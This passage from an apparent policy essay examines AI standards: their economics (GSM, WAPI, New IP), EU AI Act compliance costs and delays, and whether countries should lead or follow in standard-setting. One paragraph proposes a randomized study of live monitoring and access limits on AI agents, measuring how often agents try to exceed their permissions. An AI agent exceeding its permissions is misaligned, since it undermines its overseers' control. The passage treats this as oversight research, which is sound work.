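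The reply is persuasive for precautions that always apply, but many procedures begin only when a test detects a warning sign. If a developer's tests miss a dangerous capability, its staff can follow its safety framework perfectly without ever introducing the stronger safeguards the framework requires, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. A process standard for frontier developers would therefore offer more protection if it required basic containment, logging and a way to stop the model regardless of test results. The drawback is that developers would sometimes restrict harmless models.

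### An experiment on certification

California ran an experiment that governments could adapt to AI. Its workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, so careful employers were no more likely to be inspected than careless ones. The trade magazine ISHN reported that over the next four years, injury claims at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent compared with similar uninspected ones, with no discernible effect on profits.

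A government could offer to pay for suppliers of hiring software to get certified, and use a lottery to decide which go first and which wait two years. Before the lottery and again before the second group starts, testers posing as customers would submit the same invented applications to every product and compare how it treated different groups. The suppliers' own complaint records would be unreliable, because certified suppliers may keep better records and so appear to cause more harm. Researchers would also need to find out whether staff had changed how they worked, so that if the products were no fairer, they could tell whether the standard had failed to change conduct or had changed the wrong things.

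The study would have to be large. If certification reduced the share of products that failed a fairness test from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 300 suppliers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The EU has a particular reason to start soon, because it can collect baseline data on how hiring tools behave only before its postponed high-risk duties apply.

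There are too few frontier developers to run a randomized trial across companies. But one developer may run thousands of agent tasks a day, and could randomly assign half of them to stricter access limits and live monitoring. Researchers could then compare how often agents in each half tried to exceed their permissions and how often they succeeded. An outside evaluator should count both from complete logs of all the tasks, because closer monitoring would otherwise detect more attempts in the stricter half and make its agents look worse.

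## Whether writing the standard benefits a country's own industry

Governments also expect an economic return from standards work. China wants an early lead for its industry, and the White House wants to export American standards along with American chips. Both assume that their firms earn more when other countries follow standards those firms helped write.

The economic argument has four premises. First, a common standard leaves everyone better off than different national ones. Second, the standard's content determines how companies share the gains. Third, companies that help write the standard get a larger share, because they know early what it will require and can write their existing products into it. Fourth, this advantage lasts, because switching to another standard is expensive for a company that has built its products around one.

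### A game between two countries

*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) compares standard-setting to the "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which a couple disagree about where to spend the evening, but each would rather give in than go out alone.

Suppose Korean and Canadian companies make warehouse robots that exchange instructions in different formats. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, first for Korea's industry and then for Canada's.

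| | Canada uses the Korean format | Canada uses the Canadian format |
|---|---|---|
| Korea uses the Korean format | 100, 60 | 40, 40 |
| Korea uses the Canadian format | 10, 10 | 60, 100 |

Once both countries use the Korean format, neither gains by changing alone. Canada's payoff would fall from 60 to 40 if it switched, and Korea's from 100 to 10. The same holds, with the countries reversed, if both use the Canadian format. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one will occur. Even the country that adopts the other's format earns 20 more than it would without an agreement.

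Getting its own format adopted is worth $40 million a year to Korea's industry, the difference between $100 million and $60 million. If sending more experts raised Korea's chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, the extra experts would be worth about $4 million a year to its industry.

A large home market can make a country unwilling to switch formats. If Korean firms could earn 65 by keeping their own format while Canada kept its own, Korea would never switch, and Canada would do best to adopt Korea's format. But if both countries could earn 65 with separate formats, neither would switch, even though their combined earnings would be 160 with a common format and only 130 with separate ones.

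The choice also depends on timing. If Canadian warehouses had already installed equipment that would cost the equivalent of 25 a year to replace, adopting the Korean format would leave Canada with 35, so it would keep its own format and earn 40.

### Whether everyone gains

A lack of common standards can be expensive. Mattli and Büthe recall that NASA lost a $125 million Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor used English units while NASA used metric.

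*No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) gives the best estimate of how much trade usually grows when countries adopt a common standard. It uses a database of about 1.1 million standards documents to identify when two countries had adopted the same voluntary standard for a product, and compares the change in trade with that for products without a new common standard. Trade in the product rose by 0.59 per cent on average. The effect is small, but countries adopt common standards so often that it added about 0.30 percentage points a year to world trade growth between 1995 and 2014. That was up to 13 per cent of all trade growth, and five times the contribution of tariff cuts.

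Companies in growing industries may push for common standards, which would make the standards look more useful than they are. To check for this, Schmidt and Steingress also looked at European standards, which countries adopt together regardless of what their own firms want, and at adoptions in neighbouring countries. They found similar results.

In French customs records, sharing a standard with the importing country raised sales by 1.1 per cent among the largest quarter of exporters and had no significant effect on the others. It also did not lead more firms to start exporting. Companies have to redesign products or retool factories to meet a new standard, and large exporters can spread that cost over more sales. Since both countries in a pair use the same standard, these results show the benefit of sharing a standard but do not show that a country gains from writing it.

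### Whether the authors get more

*Patents that Match your Standards* (Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago, 2023) comes closer to measuring how much of a standard's benefit goes to those who write it. It compares the wording of 21.5 million patents with keywords from more than 600,000 standards to identify firms that already owned technology close to a new standard. In the year after the standard was published, these firms' sales rose by 5.6 per cent and their market share by 5.2 per cent. Investors revised their forecasts of the firms' earnings only when the standard's content became public, so a company with an engineer on the committee could have had valuable information before investors did.

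These firms gained because the standard matched their technology, whether or not they had helped to write it. Writing a standard therefore helps a country's industry only if it brings the standard closer to what the country's firms make. A country could lead a project, do most of the drafting and still end up with a standard that suits a foreign competitor better.

The evidence on participation itself is less clear. *The impact of participation within formal standardization on firm performance* (Wakke, Blind and Ramel, 2016) estimated how much each of 1,561 German companies should produce from its workforce and capital, then checked whether companies with more seats on national standards committees did better than expected. Manufacturers with more seats did, but the study found no clear link for service companies. Successful manufacturers can spare more engineers for committees, however,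 so their seats may partly result from good performance.

### Which national systems get their way

If writing a standard benefits a country's industry, it matters which countries influence the text. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, argue that success in ISO and IEC depends less on a country's power than on how well its domestic institutions fit the international ones.

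European countries usually have one main national standards body, organised much like ISO. It passes news of proposals down to companies and combines their wishes into a single position. The United States has several hundred standards organisations that compete with each other and earn money by selling standards. They offer news of ISO proposals as a benefit to paying members, and no one is responsible for reconciling their positions. This puts American companies at a disadvantage in committees that respond to early comments and clear national positions.

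Büthe and Mattli tested this with a survey in 2001 and 2002 that drew 1,385 responses from companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. By the public enquiry, the last good chance to change a text, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a standard that affected them, compared with under 70 per cent of American firms. After allowing for differences such as size and exports, a European firm was about 7 percentage points more likely than an American one to be "often" involved in standards work. Both European and American companies rated early involvement as by far the most important reason for success.

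First proposals also differed from American firms' existing practice somewhat more often than from European firms'. The average score was 2.42 for American firms and 2.06 for European firms, on a five-point scale where 2 meant "sometimes".

In accounting the pattern is reversed. American interests tended to prevail in the international accounting board, and American institutions are well coordinated in finance while European ones were not, according to *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their own research in The Regulatory Review. This supports their explanation over the possibility that Europe did better simply because it has more votes, although two fields are few to generalise from.

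The survey is also old, and it covered five industries, including steel, chemicals and medical devices, but not software. On this theory China should do well in ISO and IEC, because one national body gathers its firms' positions. The United States may be better placed in AI than it was in steel, since a single mirror committee covers SC 42 and ANSI runs the secretariat. But much American work on AI standards takes place at NIST, IEEE and the Linux Foundation, so a small company could still miss a proposal at ISO or IEC.

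### How long the advantage lasts

A standard can be very hard to replace once millions of people own equipment built to it. Büthe and Mattli note that engineers have not found a safe plug that fits more than a few countries' sockets, so a world standard would require replacing almost every socket in many countries.

Such cases are famous partly because they are extreme. In the 2023 study by Bergeaud and colleagues, the extra sales and market share lasted about five quarters before competitors caught up. Four years after a new standard, sector growth was 0.11 percentage points higher, mainly because of the firms that had started behind. This is better for the world economy than for a government that wants a permanent lead, since many of the firms that catch up may be foreign.

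The benefit to a company's value can last longer. Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago (2026), in *Innovation, Technology Standardization and the Value of the Firm*, estimated that a new patent raises a firm's book value by 0.8 per cent over eight years. If a standard later includes the technology, value rises by about another 0.4 per cent; otherwise, some of the initial gain disappears. The patent itself made firms more productive, while inclusion in a standard did not, but it let them charge higher markups for a time. Some of the gain to the country that writes the standard therefore comes at the expense of customers, including those at home.

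Common standards increase trade, but small exporters benefit little. Firms whose technology matches the standard also benefit, though their lead in sales usually fades within a year or two.

### GSM, WAPI and New IP

Europe's GSM standard for mobile phones is the success governments most often want to repeat. In the early 1980s European countries were building incompatible analogue networks, so a car phone could stop working at the border. Their telephone administrations began work on a shared digital system in 1982. In 1987 operators from 13 countries promised to build networks using it, and a European directive required governments to reserve the same frequencies. The first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. By the mid-2000s GSM served about 80% of the world's mobile subscribers, and in 2008 Nokia sold nearly 40% of all mobile phones.

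Motorola, an American company, held more of the patents essential to GSM than any other company and preferred to exchange them for other companies' patents. Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens had patents to trade, so they gained access to the technology cheaply, while newcomers had to pay. GSM did not protect Nokia once smartphones made software more important than radio technology, and Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013. Qualcomm, an American company whose technology had lost to GSM in Europe, later collected royalties on the 3G system that replaced GSM.

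China tried to use its home market more directly. In 2003 it published WAPI, a security method for Wi-Fi, whose original encryption had well-known flaws. China planned to require WAPI in all Wi-Fi equipment sold there, and foreign manufacturers would have to get its secret algorithm through selected Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China, the American government protested, and in April 2004 China postponed the rule indefinitely. IEEE finished its own fix for Wi-Fi security that June. In 2006 the national bodies in ISO and IEC approved the IEEE fix and rejected WAPI. China later got WAPI into phones sold at home, but these phones also supported the international standard.

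Other countries had tried to shut out foreign products this way before. Büthe and Mattli describe a 1986 Japanese ski standard that no foreign ski met. The standard was supposedly needed because Japanese snow was different. Japan withdrew it after American and European complaints, though the selling season was almost over by then.

Huawei's New IP failed at an earlier stage, as the ITU never adopted it. In September 2019 Huawei, supported by Chinese operators and the industry ministry, asked the ITU to study a new set of basic internet protocols, arguing that the existing ones could not support future uses such as holographic calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the existing protocols, replied that it saw no need to replace them and that the work would duplicate its own. Western governments also feared that the design would give states more control over what people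 do online, which Huawei denied.

| | GSM | WAPI | New IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Patents spread among firms from several countries | Secret algorithm, available through Chinese firms | Mostly Huawei's design |
| Market | Operators in 13 countries committed before launch | Large home market, but suppliers could refuse to serve it | No customers yet |
| Allies | Governments, operators and manufacturers across Europe | Few outside China | A few governments, including Russia's |
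| Timing | Operators had to replace analogue networks anyway | Wi-Fi was already in wide use | The existing protocols connected billions of people |

Timing and allies seem to explain most of the difference. GSM became available when operators were about to buy new equipment, so adopting it cost them little extra. Adopting WAPI or New IP would have meant giving up something that worked, or that IEEE would soon fix, for little in return.

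Market size alone was not enough, since China's market was large enough to make Intel hesitate but not to make it comply with WAPI. Control of the technology may even have hurt WAPI, because foreign companies had to depend on competitors, whereas several groups of companies could make money from GSM. Three well-known cases cannot show exactly how much each factor mattered, and politics was more hostile to Huawei in 2020 than to Nokia in 1991.

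### Interfaces and procedures in AI

The GSM lesson applies best to AI standards that define interfaces. If factories in 20 countries bought machines built to a Chinese standard for industrial smart terminals, replacing those machines would be expensive, and Chinese firms might hold patents that every company making them needed.

Even here, AI differs from telephones. The most successful AI interfaces so far are open protocols such as MCP, which anyone may use for free, so their authors gain familiarity and influence but little patent income. Software is also easier to adapt than a radio mast, because a developer can often write a small program that translates between two protocols. In the game, such a program might cut Canada's cost of switching from 25 to 2 or 3, and Canada would then do better to adopt the Korean format than to be the only country using its own.

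Most of the standards that governments describe as AI safety standards do not specify interfaces. Faveri and colleagues distinguish technical interoperability, which lets systems connect, from regulatory interoperability, which makes trade easier by keeping rules consistent enough across places. A risk management standard can offer only regulatory interoperability. Two companies can exchange data even if one follows ISO/IEC 42001 and the other follows no standard, and no one earns royalties when a company carries out a risk assessment. Lock-in is also weak, because a company certified to one such standard can reuse much of the work for another.

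Any gain for the country that wrote the standard must therefore come from customers' trust, easier access to foreign markets, or work for its own auditors and testers.

There is little evidence on trust. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the British science department, DSIT, reports that members of the public in its focus groups judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. A mark may therefore help to sell a product. But a Korean company that earns the mark can display it just as a British one can, so the benefit goes to certified companies in general, not especially to those from the country that wrote the standard.

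There is better data on market access, from the ISO 9000 standards on quality management. Grajek (2004) found that countries exported more when more firms at home and in the buyer's country were certified, apparently because certificates gave the firms a common language. *International Standards and International Trade* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2014) found that countries with many certificates, most of them European, gained the most. For countries with few certificates, the cost of complying made the standard a barrier to trade.

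Britain had a head start with ISO 9000 because the first edition, in 1987, drew heavily on the British standard BS 5750. In the early 1990s British organisations held more than half of the world's certificates. Authorship probably helped, since British firms already knew the requirements and British certifiers already knew how to audit them. But China now has far more certificates than any other country. In AI, the nearest equivalent to early certification is early experience with EN 18286, the only standard with legal effect under the EU's AI Act. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give organisations that advantage, because the Commission found the standard unsuitable.

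### Selling assurance

Britain hopes to earn money by checking AI systems, whoever makes them. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance, which includes audits, tests, training and advice, and that they added £1.01 billion to the economy and employed about 12,600 people. Relative to the size of the economy, the market was larger than in the United States, Germany or France. The whole British AI sector added £11.8 billion, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025). DSIT put the older market for cybersecurity assurance at nearly £4 billion.

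The figure for AI assurance includes many companies whose main business is something else. Only 84 of the 524 were specialists, and they accounted for £0.36 billion. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms such as consultancies, and 33 were companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. The number of specialists has grown quickly, though. A government study in 2023 found only 17.

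Official forecasts for 2035 vary widely. The 2024 report forecast £6.53 billion if growth continued at the pace of the previous five years, which would mean about 18 or 19 per cent a year. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised this to £18.8 billion if the government and industry remove the barriers to using AI, which is a demanding condition. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years.

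Demand is still weak. Only 44 per cent of the business leaders DSIT surveyed were comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations, and 35 per cent had heard of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Buyers also struggle to tell good assurance from bad. The roadmap describes the quality of services as unclear and cites research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that a range of factors were still holding back both supply and demand in January.

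The government has responded with an £11 million innovation fund and a plan to turn assurance into a profession. A year after the roadmap, the British Computer Society was chairing a consortium to carry out that plan, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that the industry still lacks an agreed list of the skills its staff need.

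British auditors can check companies against standards that Britain did not write, such as European or Japanese ones. DSIT reports that British buyers increasingly look to the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they choose assurance products, so foreign lawmakers are creating some of the demand. Helping to write a standard should still let a country's auditors prepare for it early, and the roadmap suggests that certifying their methods against global standards could open foreign markets to them. But Wakke and colleagues found no clear benefit from sitting on standards committees for service companies, which include assurance providers.

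The size of the market also overstates the gain to the country. When a British auditor charges a British hospital's software supplier £50,000, the auditor's income is the supplier's cost. The country gains only if the audit prevents harm, wins the supplier business it would not otherwise have had, or replaces something worse. Audits sold abroad bring money into the country, so they are a better measure of what Britain earns from leading in this field. A government that sees audits mainly as an industry may also be tempted to support standards that require more audits than safety demands.

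### Which measures of leadership predict a gain

Leadership posts predict some benefit for the companies that hold them. The evidence includes the German manufacturers and *Effects of participation in standardization on firm performance from a network perspective*, which examined 437 Chinese information technology and car firms and linked a central position in standards alliances to better performance. Posts are a weaker guide to whether a whole country benefits. EU countries hold most of the ISO and IEC secretariats, according to Kerry's *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), but Büthe and Mattli attribute European firms' success to good information and a united position, which a country can have without holding the chair. China has greatly increased its leadership posts in both bodies, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*. Yet participants told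 Kerry that when Chinese delegates tried to game the process, committees mostly weeded out the weak proposals.

The number of projects a country leads is probably the worst of the four predictors of whether its industry benefits. China's 78 AI standards will help Chinese industry to the extent that they contain technology Chinese firms already sell, which the total doesn't measure.

Schmidt and Steingress show that a standard's adoption in other countries predicts more trade, but adoption does not predict who will profit from it. A country with large exporters may gain more from a foreign standard than the country that wrote it does. If a small country writes an excellent standard on AI risk and 30 others adopt it, most of the extra sales will probably go to American and Chinese developers.

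Of the four measures, use by firms best predicts whether a standard benefits a country's own industry, and Kerry likewise calls adoption in the marketplace the main test of a standard's quality. In the ISO 9000 research, use is associated with exports even for a management-system standard, although firms that already export are also more likely to seek certificates. Use is a better predictor when combined with how much of the technology or expertise that the standard requires belongs to domestic firms, which none of the four measures covers. GSM scored highly on both in 2000. ISO/IEC 42001 contains almost no technology that anyone could own, so the firms that sell certificates and advice, wherever they are based, are likely to gain the most commercially.

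## What leadership costs, and the case for following instead

Developing a standard takes money and staff before a country's industry can gain anything from it. Governments fund grants, institutes and inspectors, and employers lend experts who could otherwise be building products. If a law relies on the standard, domestic firms may have to comply before their foreign rivals face similar duties in other markets. They may also prepare for requirements that change before the standard is finished. A government can accept some of these costs and avoid others, for example by sending experts to SC 42 without making anyone at home follow the resulting standard.

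### Public money and experts' time

Committee work needs little public money compared with testing. The EU's StandICT grants to standards experts total about €7 million, whereas Britain added £120 million to its testing institute's funding in one announcement.

Supervising compliance with a law also takes staff. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied its proposals to simplify digital law, estimated that the EU's AI Office would need 53 more people to oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models and run a supervised test environment for developers. At an assumed €60,000 per person, they would cost taxpayers about €3.2 million a year. Specialists who can question a developer's tests may well earn more than that.

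Employers pay for most of the experts' time, so this cost seldom appears in public budgets. The same document puts the salary of a mid-level compliance or cybersecurity specialist at about €70,000. If a specialist spends a fifth of their time on a standard, the employer pays €14,000 a year, or €42,000 over the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for a project. The average StandICT grant, nearly €8,000, would cover about seven months of this. A committee as large as SC 42 can start a project only after five countries promise experts, so even the smallest project would take about €210,000 worth of time.

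The loss to a small firm is larger than the salaries it pays for standards work. When one engineer spends a day a week on a standard, a company with eight engineers gives up 2.5 per cent of its engineering capacity, while a company with 8,000 gives up 0.0025 per cent.

### What one high-risk system costs

Compliance is much more expensive. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for each high-risk AI system. It attributes this range to the European Commission without naming a document, and the Commission's own calculations for its 2025 reform of the AI Act use different figures.

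According to Mills, the estimate covers systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and makers of other systems would pay more. This description fits medical devices. The Commission separately costed changes to medical-device rules in *Cost-savings* (2025), so the figure may come from that work, but this is unconfirmed. Mills also does not explain whether firms would pay the sum once or every year. The figure is best treated as a reported estimate for firms that already have most of the necessary procedures.

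Suppose a small firm sells three AI systems that read medical scans. Multiplying the estimate by three gives €71,550 to €121,200, but this assumes that the firm repeats all the work for each system. Staff training, written procedures and incident reporting can serve all three. The table assumes that such shared work makes up 40 per cent of the cost of one system.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
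|---|---|---|
| Three systems, nothing shared | €71,550 | €121,200 |
| Three systems, shared work paid for once | €52,470 | €88,880 |
| The same, with one separate outside assessment | €102,470 | €238,880 |

*Technology Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, prices the outside assessment at €50,000 to €150,000, but this is only a rough guide. The scan-reading firm might pay less, because an assessor who already reviews its devices can examine the AI at the same time. Of the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

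### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the cost to one firm range from a few thousand euros to several hundred thousand, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about quality management. A 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of compliance at 17 per cent of the investment in an AI system, or about €30,000 a year for an average product, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published soon afterwards by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk system.

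The research institute CEPS, which had helped write the Commission's study, objected to this use of its numbers. CEPS (2021) had estimated that an entirely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The think tank's figure presumably came from adding the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. But only a company with no such system would pay the full amount, and its later products would cost less. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that Commission staff left the expense out altogether because they believed most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system.

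The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a medical device maker but a poor fit for a start-up that sells hiring software. The start-up may need a whole quality management system, although if it has three products, the set-up cost falls to between €64,000 and €110,000 per product. It can now work from EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, which should at least reduce what it spends on working out what to do.

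The estimates for the whole economy are even further apart. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment expected compliance to cost providers of high-risk systems at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus around €100 million for verification. Mueller's estimate of €31 billion over five years, or about €6 billion a year, is about ten times the upper total. Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. The Commission's recent calculations use 10 per cent, the midpoint of a 5 to 15 per cent range.

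Industry groups have since offered higher figures. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year. The German AI association KIBV (2026) quotes a medium-sized industrial AI company as saying it spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without adding any value to its product. A small legal technology firm complained of about a thousand pages of relevant rules.

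Both associations want lighter rules, and the Commission had reason to keep the estimates for its own proposal low. Records of actual compliance costs would settle much of this disagreement, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet, so companies can report only what they have spent on preparing.

### Whether home firms pay first

The AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, so European firms have no legal disadvantage in their home market. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the costs. They supply much of the high-risk software that European hospitals and police forces use, and their chatbots account for over 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's threshold for the most powerful models, seven are American and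 one is European. Chinese developers pay little because they sell little in Europe.

Nagrath also objects to basing fines on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a fine of 3 per cent, the ceiling for most breaches of the high-risk rules, would be about $8.5 billion, compared with the roughly $13 billion a year its AI business was bringing in. Such a fine is a penalty for breaking the law, not a cost of complying with it, but a cautious board may well take it into account.

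The companies with the largest compliance bills are not necessarily the ones that find it hardest to pay them. Suppose compliance costs €100,000 for both a Dutch company with sales of €1 million, all in the EU, and an American rival with sales of €20 million, a tenth of them in the EU. That is 10 per cent of the Dutch company's sales and 0.5 per cent of the American company's. The American company can also launch at home and enter Europe once it can afford to, whereas the Dutch company has to comply before it sells anything at home. Nagrath is probably right about who will pay the largest bills, but European start-ups still have reason to complain. Both kinds of company will try to pass some of the cost on to customers, including public hospitals.

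If the two companies later compete in Brazil, the Dutch company's early spending will help it there only if Brazilian buyers or regulators ask for something similar. Otherwise it will have paid for procedures that its rival does not need there.

### The price of unfinished standards

Companies that prepare before a standard is ready may need more legal advice and have to repeat the work. The Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the AI Act early and asked how much their costs would rise without harmonised standards. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The rest gave no figure.

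From these answers, the Commission estimated an average increase of 34 per cent. It applied this to the 2021 totals and concluded that missing standards would cost companies an extra €68 million to €204 million a year.

This evidence is thin, because only 44 companies responded to the survey and the percentages imply that either 15 or 30 of them answered this question. One can also reproduce the 34 per cent average exactly by using the midpoint of each range, 80 per cent for the highest group, and zero for every company that gave no figure. Excluding the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to about 57 per cent and the extra cost to between €113 million and €340 million. But companies that hoped for a postponement had a reason to give high figures.

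Standards would not remove all the uncertainty. When the Commission consulted small and medium-sized firms, 30 per cent named the law's scope and the question of which rules applied as a difficulty, compared with 18 per cent who named access to standards, guidance or other tools. A firm that doesn't know whether its software counts as high-risk may pay a lawyer before it consults any standards.

### How competitiveness changed the European plan

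When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, most of its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start two years later. That September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He reported that 70 per cent of foundation models, the large models on which others build AI products, had come from the United States since 2017, and argued that Europe's accumulated rules were making it harder for companies to innovate and grow. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the Act until its drawbacks were better understood.

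In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause. In October EAIF (2025), an association of European AI companies, called for a pause of at least 12 to 24 months. Consumer groups and some standards bodies opposed a delay because companies might stop investing in compliance. Many businesses the Commission consulted wanted limited changes rather than a complete rewrite, which would have created new uncertainty.

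In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to start the duties for high-risk AI systems once standards or other support became available, or at a final deadline if they did not. This would have spared companies from complying without guidance. But nobody would have known in advance exactly when the duties would start, and companies that disliked them would have had a reason to prolong the drafting of the standards.

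Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for hiring tools.

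In the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, lawmakers say that late standards and delays in setting up national supervisors made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. They thus attributed part of the burden to the EU's own delays rather than to the duties, which they left largely in place.

Lawmakers did change some details. Machinery will follow its own safety law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but must still take measures to help them learn. The Commission had expected its original proposals to save €297 million to €433 million a year, including about €223 million from removing companies' training duty altogether. Because lawmakers kept a milder duty, the saving will probably be smaller.

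### Bought time or weaker protection

The reform disappointed people who wanted fewer rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. The history of European medical device rules supports this worry. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 and then repeatedly extended the deadlines, which now fall between 2027 and 2029, depending on the device. The extra time did not solve the problems with the rules. In December 2025 the Commission acknowledged that they had raised safety standards but had also contributed to high costs for small firms and fewer available devices, and it proposed simplifying the rules.

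Others think the EU gave up too much. The digital rights group EDRi, quoted in CIO Dive, called the Commission's 2025 proposals a "sweeping deregulation agenda". The delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans before December 2027 with less protection, because companies that sell software to rank applicants do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data or human oversight. Discrimination law still protects these applicants, but they may never learn that software treated them unfairly.

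A transitional rule will prolong the effect. Once a company has put a type of high-risk system on the market, it can keep selling that type after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Act already had this exemption, but the postponement extends it to hiring tools that reach the market during the extra 16 months. Frequent updates should limit how long software stays exempt.

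Both complaints have some merit. As Raposo objects, the reform leaves most duties as demanding as before. It also leaves people without the protection those duties provide for longer. The Commission judged the delay to people's rights "proportionate", but it calculated companies' savings without estimating how many people would be harmed in the meantime.

Whether the trade was worthwhile depends mostly on how companies and standards bodies use the time. CEN plans to publish the risk management standard in March 2027, which would leave hiring-software companies about nine months to apply it. Elianne Anemaat of the consultancy ADC warned in CFOtech UK that organisations that wait for final guidelines will create unnecessary work for themselves. Consultancies benefit from such advice, but it is sensible for work that any version of the standard would require, such as listing a company's AI systems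 and recording where their training data came from. If the standards are late again, companies that prepared early will have reason to wait next time.

### The case for following

A country can avoid most of this by letting others go first. It can adopt international standards unchanged, wait until they are stable before making any compulsory, and use its specialists for other work. Its companies then work to the same standards as their customers abroad. They can still benefit from the trade that common standards bring, and any head start foreign firms gain from a standard usually fades.

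Moldova comes close to this model. Its national standards body was not one of CEN's 34 members when the European data quality standards came out in 2025, so it had no vote on them. It is nevertheless gradually replacing conflicting national standards with European ones, some of which come from ISO and IEC, under its association agreement with the EU. It competes for software business in other ways, such as by charging companies in its IT park a single tax of 7 per cent of turnover. A Moldovan firm that writes software for German customers would gain nothing from a separate Moldovan standard on AI risk and would have to pay for two sets of procedures.

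Staying off standards committees saves little money. Three experts who each gave a fifth of their time would together cost €42,000 a year at the Commission's salary figure, and less at Moldovan wages. Experts are scarcer than money, so a ministry with five AI specialists may protect more patients by having them check the software its hospitals buy than by sending them to meetings where 20 other countries are already raising the same objections.

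Followers also learn from the leaders' mistakes. A country that copied the AI Act in 2024 would have spent less by waiting, because the EU changed the Act's staff training duty and its August 2026 deadline within two years.

The argument for following works best for vocabulary, file formats and basic management procedures, where agreeing on an answer matters more than which answer is chosen. It is weaker for standards that involve judgements about acceptable harm.

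### The costs of having no say

The most obvious risk is that the standard will not suit the follower's companies or people. The safety institutes' joint tests showed that a test method can be less reliable in some languages than in others, and a committee without Icelandic experts is unlikely to check whether its method works in Icelandic. If the method misses dangerous answers in that language, certified systems will be less safe for Icelanders than for everyone else.

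Companies in a country that follows also learn late what a standard will require, and may first see the text when they buy the published version. The country's regulators miss the committee's reasoning. A clause on acceptable risk may be short, but the people who argued over it for two years know which alternatives the committee rejected and why. An inspector without that knowledge may have to hire a foreign consultant to interpret the rules.

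A government that copies a standard still has to make political decisions. If it adopts ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged and passes no law, it leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept. If it copies European standards instead, it takes on choices that other countries' legislators made, and any changes they make later. Those changes could also disrupt its companies' plans if they had prepared for the EU AI Act's August 2026 deadline.

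A country can roughly compare these costs with the price of taking part by counting the home firms that must follow the standard. Suppose it sends three experts for three years, each for a fifth of their time, at a total cost of €126,000. Suppose they have a one in ten chance of removing a requirement that would cost each firm €10,000 a year for five years. The expected saving is €5,000 per firm, so the effort breaks even at about 25 firms. A better chance of success or a more expensive requirement would lower that number.

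### Who should lead and who should follow

The EU, the United States and China easily pass this test and have many experts to send. Broad participation costs them little compared with the size of the market it affects. Deciding when to make standards compulsory is harder, because compliance costs far more than committee work. The European experience suggests waiting until at least the main standards and the supervisors are ready, unless the harm from waiting is serious enough to justify the extra cost of acting early.

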